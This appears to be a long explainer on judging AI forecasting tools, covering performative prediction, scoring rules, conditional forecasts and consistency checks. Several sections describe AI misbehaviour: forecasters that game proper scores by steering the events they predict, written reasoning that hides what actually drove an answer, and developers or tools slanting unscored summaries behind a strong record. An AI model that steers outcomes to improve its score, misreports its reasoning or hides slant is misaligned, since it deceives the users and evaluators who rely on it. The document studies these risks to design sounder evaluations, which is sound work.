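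*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of machine learning predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In one of its examples, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges more interest, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The paper defines two goals for such models. A performatively stable model has the lowest average error of any model on the outcomes it helps to cause, so retraining it on those outcomes changes nothing. A performatively optimal model has the lowest average error when every model is scored on the outcomes that it would itself help to cause.

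The stable and optimal forecasts can differ even for a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one example, the coin comes up heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, and the coin then comes up heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the coin then comes up heads only 77% of the time.

### A better score for a false forecast

Suppose that publishing a forecast of p gives an event the probability q = 0.2 + 0.6p. The only self-consistent forecast is 50%, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The expected Brier score is still q − 2pq + p², but q now depends on p:

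(0.2 + 0.6p) − 2p(0.2 + 0.6p) + p² = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

| Published forecast | Probability afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The true forecast, 50%, has the worst expected score. A forecast of 100% is wrong by 20 points, which adds a penalty of 0.04. But it also raises the event's probability from 50% to 80%, which lowers q(1 − q), the part of the score that normally doesn't depend on the forecast, from 0.25 to 0.16. A proper score can therefore reward steering (here, pushing an event towards certainty) over telling the truth. The log score rules out forecasts of 0% and 100%, but it still favours a forecast of about 84% (or 16%) over 50%, although the event's probability is then only 70% (or 30%).

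Some events have several self-consistent forecasts, meaning forecasts that match the event's probability once people have reacted to them. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Under their formula for how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so a forecast that probably spares the bank scores the same as one that probably ruins it. A forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected score of 0.054, which is better than either because lower Brier scores are better.

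Heitzig proposes that the forecaster report a range in such cases, so that it can't choose which forecast comes true. But he notes that it is hard to reward honest ranges with proper scoring rules, so his proposal would make it harder to keep a scored record.

Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that selection can also produce steering, so a tool doesn't have to plan it. If a company tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the best live score, it may keep a version whose bold forecasts pushed events towards the outcomes it predicted. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some training methods avoid this problem. If each update treats past outcomes as fixed and moves the forecasts towards them, the model settles on self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions.

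### How much influence it takes

Influence can be measured as the number of percentage points an event's probability moves for each point added to the forecast. In the first example it is 0.6, or 60%. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, works out the report with the best expected Brier score. If the self-consistent forecast is p and the influence is α, the best report is

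p + α(p − 0.5)/(1 − 2α),

as long as α is below one half and the result lies between 0 and 100%. For an event with a self-consistent forecast of 70%, this gives:

| Influence | Best report | Probability afterwards | Improvement in expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.2% | 70.0% | 0.000004 |
| 10% | 72.5% | 70.3% | 0.0005 |
| 25% | 80% | 72.5% | 0.005 |
| 40% | 100% | 82% | 0.03 |

In the last row the formula would exceed 100%, so the best report is 100%. The invented tool would need an influence of 25% on such questions to gain 0.005, the amount by which it trails the market. To reach its score of 0.09 entirely by influencing events that would otherwise be coin flips, it would need an influence of 82%, which is hard to believe for 300 varied questions.

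Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for any yes/no question scored with the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most the influence times the report's distance from 50%. An influence of 2% can therefore distort a forecast by at most one percentage point. If a tool has less influence than that, steering poses little risk to its users on any single question.

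Other scoring rules can reduce the distortion further. For yes/no questions, a designer who knows an upper limit on the influence can choose a proper score that keeps forecasts as close to honest as she likes. But that score has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues say this might mean paying an expert millions of dollars near 67% and a few cents near 50%. For questions with three or more possible answers, they prove that no proper score can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. When they simulated 948 questions with five possible answers, the report with the best expected Brier score was off by 0.10 on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors.

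This problem doesn't affect the maker's score of 0.09 if nobody who could influence the events saw the forecasts in time. But such a record doesn't show how the tool would forecast once ministers and traders start to follow it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reports that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that a computational test can't distinguish from the true outcomes. A good fit between forecasts and events therefore doesn't prove that the tool didn't influence them.

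### Warnings that prevent the harm

A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which keeps cases down.

Suppose a health ministry acts whenever a tool puts the chance of an outbreak above 50%. An outbreak is 80% likely without action and 10% likely with it. No forecast is self-consistent, because a forecast above 50% lowers the probability to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%. The earlier argument that a self-consistent forecast must exist doesn't apply here, because the probability of an outbreak jumps when the forecast passes 50%. A forecast of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.58. The best available expected score is 0.25,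 for a forecast of exactly 50%, but the ministry then doesn't act and the outbreak remains 80% likely.

Ten successful warnings of this kind among 300 questions would worsen a mean score from 0.09 to 0.106. A buyer who compared tools only by score would therefore penalize a tool for warnings that had protected the public. But a maker shouldn't be able to excuse every false alarm as an averted disaster. It should state in advance which action would make the warning obsolete, and then show that someone took that action.

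Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by forecasting only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite researchers who limited Covid-19 forecasts to horizons too short for new health measures to have much effect. However, such forecasts come too late to prompt those measures.

### Evidence that forecasts change behaviour

The best-known experiments concern election forecasts. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, first showed 4,151 people a projection for an imaginary Senate race. Those who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5%. Those who read the equivalent forecast, an 87% chance of winning, expected her to get 64.6% of the vote.

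They then had 1,171 people play an election game for money. Each player began with $15 and joined one of two teams for each of five rounds. After seeing a projected vote share and a probability of victory, both chosen at random, a player could pay $1 to vote. Each member of the winning team gained $2, and each member of the losing team lost $2. A probability 20 points away from even odds lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2). The projected vote shares, which varied only between 40% and 60%, had no detectable effect.

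The game shows that a probability can discourage people from voting, but it leaves out party loyalty and a sense of duty. The game also found no difference between players whose team was ahead and those whose team was behind, so it doesn't show that a forecast would change who wins. Field experiments suggest smaller effects. *When Predictions Become News*, whose author discloses consulting income from an investor in the prediction market Kalshi, describes a rerun of a Massachusetts election that had ended in a tie. Researchers told some voters about the tie, which barely affected turnout. But Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories in which turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. Exit polls are much more conclusive than a forecast, which may explain the difference.

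Prediction markets have made such probabilities more visible. Lee (2026), in *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters*, reports a survey in which market odds changed voters' views of which candidates were electable. This does not show that the odds changed votes. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* reports that a US regulator warned a court of effects on voter preferences and turnout. The appeals court found too little concrete evidence to pause Kalshi's election contracts, and the regulator dropped its appeal in May 2025.

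These studies tested polls, statistical forecasts and market odds, so we can only guess how much AI forecasts influence elections. A small effect on votes could still matter in a close race. Suppose two candidates are level, the margin between them is uncertain by about three percentage points (one standard deviation), and raising one candidate's published forecast from 50% to 70% shifts the margin by half a point in that candidate's favour. The candidate's chance of winning rises to 56.6%. That is a 6.6-point rise from a 20-point change in the forecast, an influence of about 33%, which is enough to reward serious steering. The same half-point shift would hardly change the probability in a race with a ten-point lead.

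AI forecasters could gain influence quickly if many people consult the same few. Harford warns that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and finds it "not wholly reassuring" that powerful companies control the systems that make them.

### Forecasts that move the benchmark price

A tool can affect its score without affecting the event if its forecasts move the market price that evaluators compare it with. On election night in 2018, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that US government bond yields briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The timing suggests that some traders followed the forecast, though others may have misread the same counts.

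Suppose a tool publishes a forecast of 80% when the market price is 60%, and its readers' trades push the price to 65%. The effect on the tool's score depends on how the evaluator uses the price. If she scores open questions by their squared distance from a later price, as ForecastBench originally did, the tool's penalty falls from 0.04 to 0.0225, although nothing has yet shown that its forecast was right. If she instead waits for the outcome and measures the tool's lead over the market, its expected lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.0225, assuming 80% was correct, because the market price now reflects part of its forecast.

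Using the price from just before the tool published or traded solves the problem in both cases. This is harder when an AI company bets all the time, as Alexander reports some do on Kalshi and Polymarket, because the earlier price may already reflect the company's forecasts.

Thinly traded markets are the easiest to move. *When Predictions Become News* estimates that a little over $30,000 would have pushed JD Vance's price in Kalshi's presidential market from 30 to 33 cents, though probably only briefly, and that far less would have moved the market on Ohio's 2028 Senate race. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*, 1% of Polymarket's wallets accounted for 68% of the trading on the 2026 congressional races, and most of the thousands of state-level markets had hardly any trading. A popular AI forecast could shift the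 price in such a market without anyone intending to manipulate it.

### Scoring only withheld forecasts

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes hiding a small, random share of an AI's answers from everyone, so that they can't influence events, and scoring only those answers. Published answers don't affect the AI's score, so its best strategy is to state the probability that would hold if nobody read the forecast.

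The hidden forecasts should be chosen at random, because a maker that could choose them would pick the easy ones. They also have to stay hidden until the outcome. The maker could prove when each forecast was made by publishing a hash of it in advance.

A score on unread forecasts doesn't measure the accuracy of the ones people read. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a prediction was published, the company earned 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted profit, so publishing a correct hidden prediction of 6 led to an actual profit of 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. Heitzig objects that the network predicts the wrong thing, because it predicts what would happen if no one read the prediction, which is never the situation of a user who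 reads it.

Hiding forecasts also makes the tool's comparison with the market less precise. If a maker withheld 10% of its 300 forecasts and only those 30 counted, the standard error of the comparison would rise from 0.0046 to 0.015. And hardly anyone would want to withhold a forecast of an epidemic just to prevent it from influencing the outcome it is scored on.

A larger random split could measure the tool's influence directly. The maker would publish half of the tool's 70% forecasts, hide the rest, and compare how often the events happened in each half. With 150 questions per half, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more, so it would miss most realistic effects.

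### Conditional forecasts

If a forecast affects an event only through somebody's decision, the forecaster can give a separate probability for each decision. In the outbreak example, the tool would give a probability of 80% if the ministry does nothing and 10% if it acts. Both numbers stay correct after publication. If the ministry acts, the evaluator scores the 10% forecast, and the expected Brier score is 0.09 instead of 0.58. Boeken and colleagues prove that this method works when the decision captures the forecast's entire effect. The method would fail if the public also read the forecast and stayed at home.

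Conditional forecasts create a new temptation to lie, because nobody can check the probability for the option not taken. Both Hudson and Boeken et al. use an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose a company is choosing between two launch plans, A with a 50% chance of success and B with a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the company chooses A and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she falsely gives A a 20% chance, the company chooses B, and her honest 25% has an expected score of 0.19. The lie halves the company's chance of success but improves her expected score, and the outcome of plan B can't expose it.

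The company could remove the temptation by choosing its plan partly at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that honesty becomes the best strategy if every option has some chance of being chosen and the scores are adjusted for those chances. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the drawbacks. The company must sometimes carry out a plan it believes is worse, and the scores become more erratic the less often it does so. If it chose plan B one time in a hundred, the usual adjustment would multiply the score for B by 100. A health ministry could not use this method to decide whether to respond to an epidemic, because it could not accept even a small chance of deliberately ignoring one.

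Boeken and colleagues suggest another correction. They estimate the unavoidable part of the score and subtract it, so that a forecaster gains nothing by making events easier to predict. This requires at least two outcomes for the same forecast and decision, which is feasible for a model that rates thousands of loans but not for an election forecast, because the election happens only once. Pooling different questions to get enough outcomes would turn the correction into a calibration test, which an uninformative forecaster can pass.

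### Scoring forecasters against each other

To remedy this, Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters for conditional forecasts and subtracting the average of the others' scores from each forecaster's own. The company in the example then acts on the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one forecaster falsely gives plan A 20% and her rival honestly gives it 50%, the company still chooses A. The liar's expected Brier score is 0.34, which is 0.09 worse than her rival's 0.25. If both had lied, either could have done better by telling the truth.

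Hudson proves that under this arrangement the company gets its preferred plan and honest forecasts for it, as long as each forecaster responds in its own best interest to the others. He also proves that no other kind of scoring rule can do this without favouring some outcomes over others. In a simulation with eight possible actions, models trained in the usual way became more accurate about the actions they had induced but less accurate overall. Models trained on the joint score stayed accurate about all the actions, and training on that score also removed steering that a model had already learned. But the theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which isn't true of rival companies with different information. Hudson lists this as the main gap in the theory.

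Metaculus' peer score already subtracts the other forecasters' average, although most of its questions aren't conditional. For ordinary forecasts, subtracting a rival's score gives only partial protection. Suppose a rival reports the self-consistent forecast m and has no influence, while the tool reports r and has influence α. The tool's expected lead in Brier score is

(2α − 1)(r − m)².

With an influence below 50%, the lead is negative, because the event's probability ends up closer to the rival's forecast than to the tool's. The tool that gained 0.005 by reporting 80% instead of 70% would lose to an honest rival by 0.005. With an influence above 50%, the tool beats an honest rival by steering. In the first example, the tool that reports 100% scores 0.20, which beats the 0.25 of a rival who stays at 50%.

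## What forecasting accuracy says about other kinds of reasoning

Suppose the invented tool's score of 0.09 has passed every test so far, and a city council wants to use the tool while it debates rent control. If the council asks how likely rents are to rise by more than 5% within a year, the tool's record is good evidence of how far to trust its answer. But the council will probably also ask it to summarise the studies on rent control, judge whether an earlier cap reduced building, recommend a policy, or explain why tenants' groups and landlords disagree. The council can't check those answers by waiting to see what happens, as it can with the rent forecast.

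### The argument for transfer

A forecaster has to find relevant information, judge which sources to believe, and say how sure she is. Summarising studies takes the same skills, so a tool that forecasts well should be good at that too. *Martingale Score* (2025), a study of how language models update their beliefs, similarly calls forecasting "a strong proxy for rational reasoning under uncertainty", because accurate forecasts require a model to seek evidence and update in proportion to it.

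The argument needs three premises:

- The tool's accuracy comes from weighing evidence about the subject, and not from a shortcut that works only on scored questions.
- The tool works in the same way when nobody will score the answer.
- The new task needs no important skill that forecasting leaves untested.

A bot builder interviewed by Dhawka and colleagues described a success that only partly fits the first premise. The question depended on how many "Freedom Cities" a website listed. The bot took an image of the page, counted 29 dots, and found that the page's author had changed jobs around the time the updates stopped. It concluded that probably nobody had updated the page, and gave 29 a probability of 90%. Such thorough research would also help with a summary of rent studies. But the bot succeeded by recognizing that the website was neglected, which is little evidence of how well it understands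 cities.

Another builder complained that questions in a small tournament used for testing either resolved very quickly or depended heavily on chance. Dhawka and colleagues add that tournament questions may not reflect real conditions, and that the rules stop people from intervening while a bot forecasts. A council, by contrast, would ask follow-up questions. Dhawka and colleagues leave open whether the builders' strategies work outside tournaments.

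Skill at forecasting one subject doesn't always carry over even to forecasting another. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that adding recent news made language models more accurate in some subjects and less accurate in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events. Paleka and colleagues (2025) saw little evidence that good results on forecasting benchmarks, whose questions are skewed, carried over to forecasting in general.

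### Conditional and causal questions

To advise on a policy, a tool has to estimate what would happen under each option. The closest forecasting questions are conditional ones. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to think AI is still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but expect it to improve gradually.

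Lee and colleagues have since measured the problem in the strategy game FreeCiv. They paused eight games and asked 24 models how likely various later events were. Then they revealed one fact about what happened after the pause and asked again. They knew from repeated runs of each game how much the fact should have changed each forecast.

When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that their new forecasts were, on average, no more accurate than their old ones. Their mean squared error was 0.119, while a forecaster who ignored the fact and used base rates from other games would have scored 0.064. No model beat 0.064, though most ran at low reasoning settings.

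Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a council, because it doesn't isolate causes. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy may help them win and then continue. Suppose the economy before the vote is equally likely to be good or bad, and the Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy stays bad 70% of the time and a good one turns bad 20% of the time. The economy will then be bad after 53% of Democratic wins and 33% of Republican wins, even though the winner has no effect on it. A tool that gave those two numbers would get the best possible expected score, but a reader could easily conclude from them that Democrats harm the economy.

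One remedy is to make a separate forecast for every combination of background facts, and then compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes/no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method will still give the wrong answer if the tool leaves out a fact that matters.

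Researchers can observe cause and effect directly in a simulation. According to Alexander, the institute is using FreeCiv for this because a researcher can reload a saved game and change only one thing. In a study published in November 2026, Lee and colleagues instead tested causal forecasts in a disease simulator. They described an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people and asked how many more would be infected if 25, 50 or 90% of them received a vaccine.

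All 23 models that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. This is encouraging, but that forecast was easy to beat. When the models forecast the same epidemics without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same information. A vaccine also obviously reduces infections, whereas people often disagree even about the direction of a policy's effects.

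### Forecasts of AI progress

A forecaster with an excellent general record can do badly in one subject. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, despite their strong records in geopolitics, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

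AI forecasters made the same kind of mistake. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September, although mathematicians haven't yet formally validated the result. If the result is correct, a 5% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.90.

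Forecasts of AI progress were close on some tests and too low on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, and the actual score was 40.7%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, forecasters expected 62% and the best system reached 82%.

Todd says that in early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. Expecting a partial return to normal is sensible in most subjects, which may be why general forecasting skill helped so little here.

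Language models may underestimate fast growth more generally. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile only a quarter of the time. Lee and colleagues found that in FreeCiv, where most quantities grow strongly, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time for forecasts 150 turns ahead. For forecasts of historical US measles cases 20 weeks ahead, the figure was 82%. If the invented tool's 0.09 came from questions about slow-moving matters, its record wouldn't show this weakness.

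### Near-term accuracy and long-range risk

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasting threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, in some cases as far ahead as 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on those 38 questions to their views of the distant future.

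Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Expecting faster progress in all technology would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate technology forecasts worse.

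The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. If the more accurate forecasters also understood the distant future better, their estimates would probably have differed consistently from everyone else's. Short-term skill may still be useful over long periods, because nobody knows the true risks, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of one person's accuracy, which pushes any correlation towards zero. But a reader can't use these short-term scores to decide between someone who puts the risk of human extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 10%. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

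### What a record adds to general capability

Forecasting skill might transfer because it largely reflects how capable a model is in general. Lee and colleagues compared the 24 models' combined scores in their simulations with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many public benchmarks on one scale. The rank correlation was 0.86. This supports the argument for transfer, since a more capable model will usually summarise studies better too. It also makes the forecasting record less informative, because a buyer could get much of the same information by looking up the underlying model on the index.

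To find out whether forecasting is also a distinct skill, Lee and colleagues compared their scores with three other forecasting leaderboards, before and after allowing for general capability:

| Leaderboard | Correlation | After allowing for capability |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| ProphetArena | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| ForecastBench | 0.37 | −0.25 |

The 95% intervals for all three adjusted figures include zero, so a separate forecasting skill may exist, but there are too few models here to confirm it. It may also be more than one skill. In FreeCiv, the models that did best on rare events tended to do worst on questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95% (rank correlation −0.70). A model that gives low probabilities to everything does well on rare events without any insight into them.

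A forecasting record still adds information that a capability index lacks, because it covers the whole tool, including the scaffold, and can show how well calibrated the tool is. This information is useful to a council that wants more forecasts, but less useful for judging a summary that contains no probabilities.

### The number and the explanation

The Brier score does not measure the reasons a tool gives. Suppose a council is dealing with a dispute over rents, and two tools both tell it that rents have an 80% chance of rising by more than 5%. One attributes the rise to a shortage of new homes, and the other to landlords who agree prices among themselves. If rents rise by that much, both tools score 0.04, although they gave the council conflicting explanations.

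The reasons a tool gives for a forecast may not describe how it reached its number. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested a small language model trained for forecasting. They removed supporting articles from its prompt and compared its answers and written reasoning before and after. In 23% of the cases where the missing evidence had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning didn't change to match. When they planted false evidence in the prompt, the reasoning failed to show its influence only 2.9% of the time.

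They also made a larger model from the same family answer before writing any reasoning. Its answer and confidence were mostly the same as when it reasoned first, and reasoning first improved accuracy only slightly. The model therefore wrote much of its argument after it had, in effect, settled on its forecast.

The problem isn't limited to specialised models like these. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers gave language models hints along with a question. The models, including advanced reasoning models, often used the hints without mentioning them in their explanations.

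A reader can't tell what influenced an answer by checking that the explanation mentions the right things. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) sorted 1,456 explanations of soccer forecasts by whether they mentioned factors such as betting odds, injuries and recent form, and warns that mentioning a factor doesn't show that it influenced the forecast. The approach Sarfati and colleagues took is more informative. If the council's tool says it relied mainly on one study, somebody can remove that study from its documents and see whether the answer changes.

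Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable for the process as well as the forecast itself, because a good exercise makes experts and decision-makers think together. A council that only reads an AI tool's answer misses this benefit, and even an honest explanation from the tool may be a poor substitute for working through the problem.

### How an accurate tool can be slanted

Scoring discourages slanted forecasts. If a tool adds 10 percentage points to one party's chance of winning every election, its expected Brier score worsens by 0.01 per question. But if it summarises the studies on rent control and leaves out most of those that favour one side, its forecasting record stays the same, and every sentence in the summary could still be true.

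A developer can unintentionally build a tool that forecasts accurately but slants its summaries. The developer might tune the forecasts on resolved questions and the summaries on users' ratings. If users give higher ratings to summaries that agree with them, the summaries will drift towards what users already believe while the forecasts stay accurate. A dishonest developer could also create the slant on purpose, using an excellent forecasting record to win trust for answers that nobody can score.

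The average can even hide a slant in the scored forecasts. Suppose the tool shifts 15 politically sensitive forecasts out of 300 by 20 percentage points in one party's favour. Its expected mean score worsens by

15 × 0.2² / 300 = 0.002,

which is less than half the standard error of 0.0046 in its comparison with the market. Looking at those 15 questions alone wouldn't settle the matter either. If the events are close to coin flips, luck typically moves the share that happen by about 13 points.

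### Checks that need no outcome

An evaluator can check whether a tool's answers are consistent with each other even when no outcome will show whether they are right. Suppose the tool gives each of the two candidates in an election a 60% chance of winning. Someone who relied on those probabilities would accept 60 cents as a fair price for a contract that pays $1 if a given candidate wins. Buying one contract on each candidate would cost $1.20 and pay back $1, a loss of 20 cents whoever wins.

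Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score based on the profit that a trader could guarantee against a tool's forecasts. They tested ten logical rules. The negation rule requires the chances of an event happening and not happening to add up to 100%. The conditional rule requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, to equal the probability of both. They then checked how well violations of the rules predicted the Brier scores of forecasters built on models from 2024:

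| Measure | Correlation on questions from forecasting sites | Correlation on questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of the conditional rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Violations of the negation rule | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional rule predicted accuracy well, but the ten rules together predicted it only slightly better than a general knowledge test did. Some of the correlation probably arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

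A tool that answers 50% to every question is useless but can pass several of these checks. A biased tool can pass all of them if its errors are consistent, for example if it gives one candidate 90% and the other 10% in an even race. Making a tool more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy certain rules. It became more consistent on those rules, but it didn't reliably become more consistent on others or more accurate.

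*Martingale Score* uses a check that works for opinions as well as forecasts, and applies it to debates from the online forum ChangeMyView and to forecasting questions. If further thought can be expected to raise a tool's 60% forecast, the forecast should already be higher. Over many questions, the tool's starting view therefore shouldn't predict which way it will move. If high forecasts tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the tool is probably just reinforcing its first impression. A tool that never revises its views would also pass the check.

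The council could check for slant by showing the tool two versions of a study that differ only in whether they report that rent control reduced construction. If the tool reports serious flaws in the methods of one version and praises the same methods in the other, its assessment depends on the study's conclusion. But a tool could assess both versions the same way and still be wrong about the methods.

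### Agreement with accurate forecasters

An evaluator can also score a tool's forecasts by their squared distance from the median forecast of a panel with a good record, much as ForecastBench once scored open questions against the crowd forecast. This method gives immediate scores, even for questions about 2040 or 2100. It works well if the panel is usually closer to the truth than the tool is and the tool can't see the panel's answers.

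The forecasts about Millennium Prize Problems show how scoring a tool against a panel of top forecasters can fail. Suppose one tool had matched the panel's 5% and another had said 60%. Scored against the panel, the first would have had a penalty of 0 and the second 0.30. If the September solution holds up, the second tool will have the better Brier score, 0.16 compared with 0.90. On a question that never resolves, nobody would discover that the panel-based ranking was wrong.

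Hiding the panel's answers prevents copying, but the tool and the panel may still share a mistake, especially if the panel consists of other AI tools trained on mostly the same text. Agreement is better evidence when the panel's members have different sources and sympathies. The council could ask one adviser to the tenants and one to the landlords to mark what the tool's summary left out or got wrong. Each has a reason to look for errors that the other might welcome, though both may miss a mistake they share.
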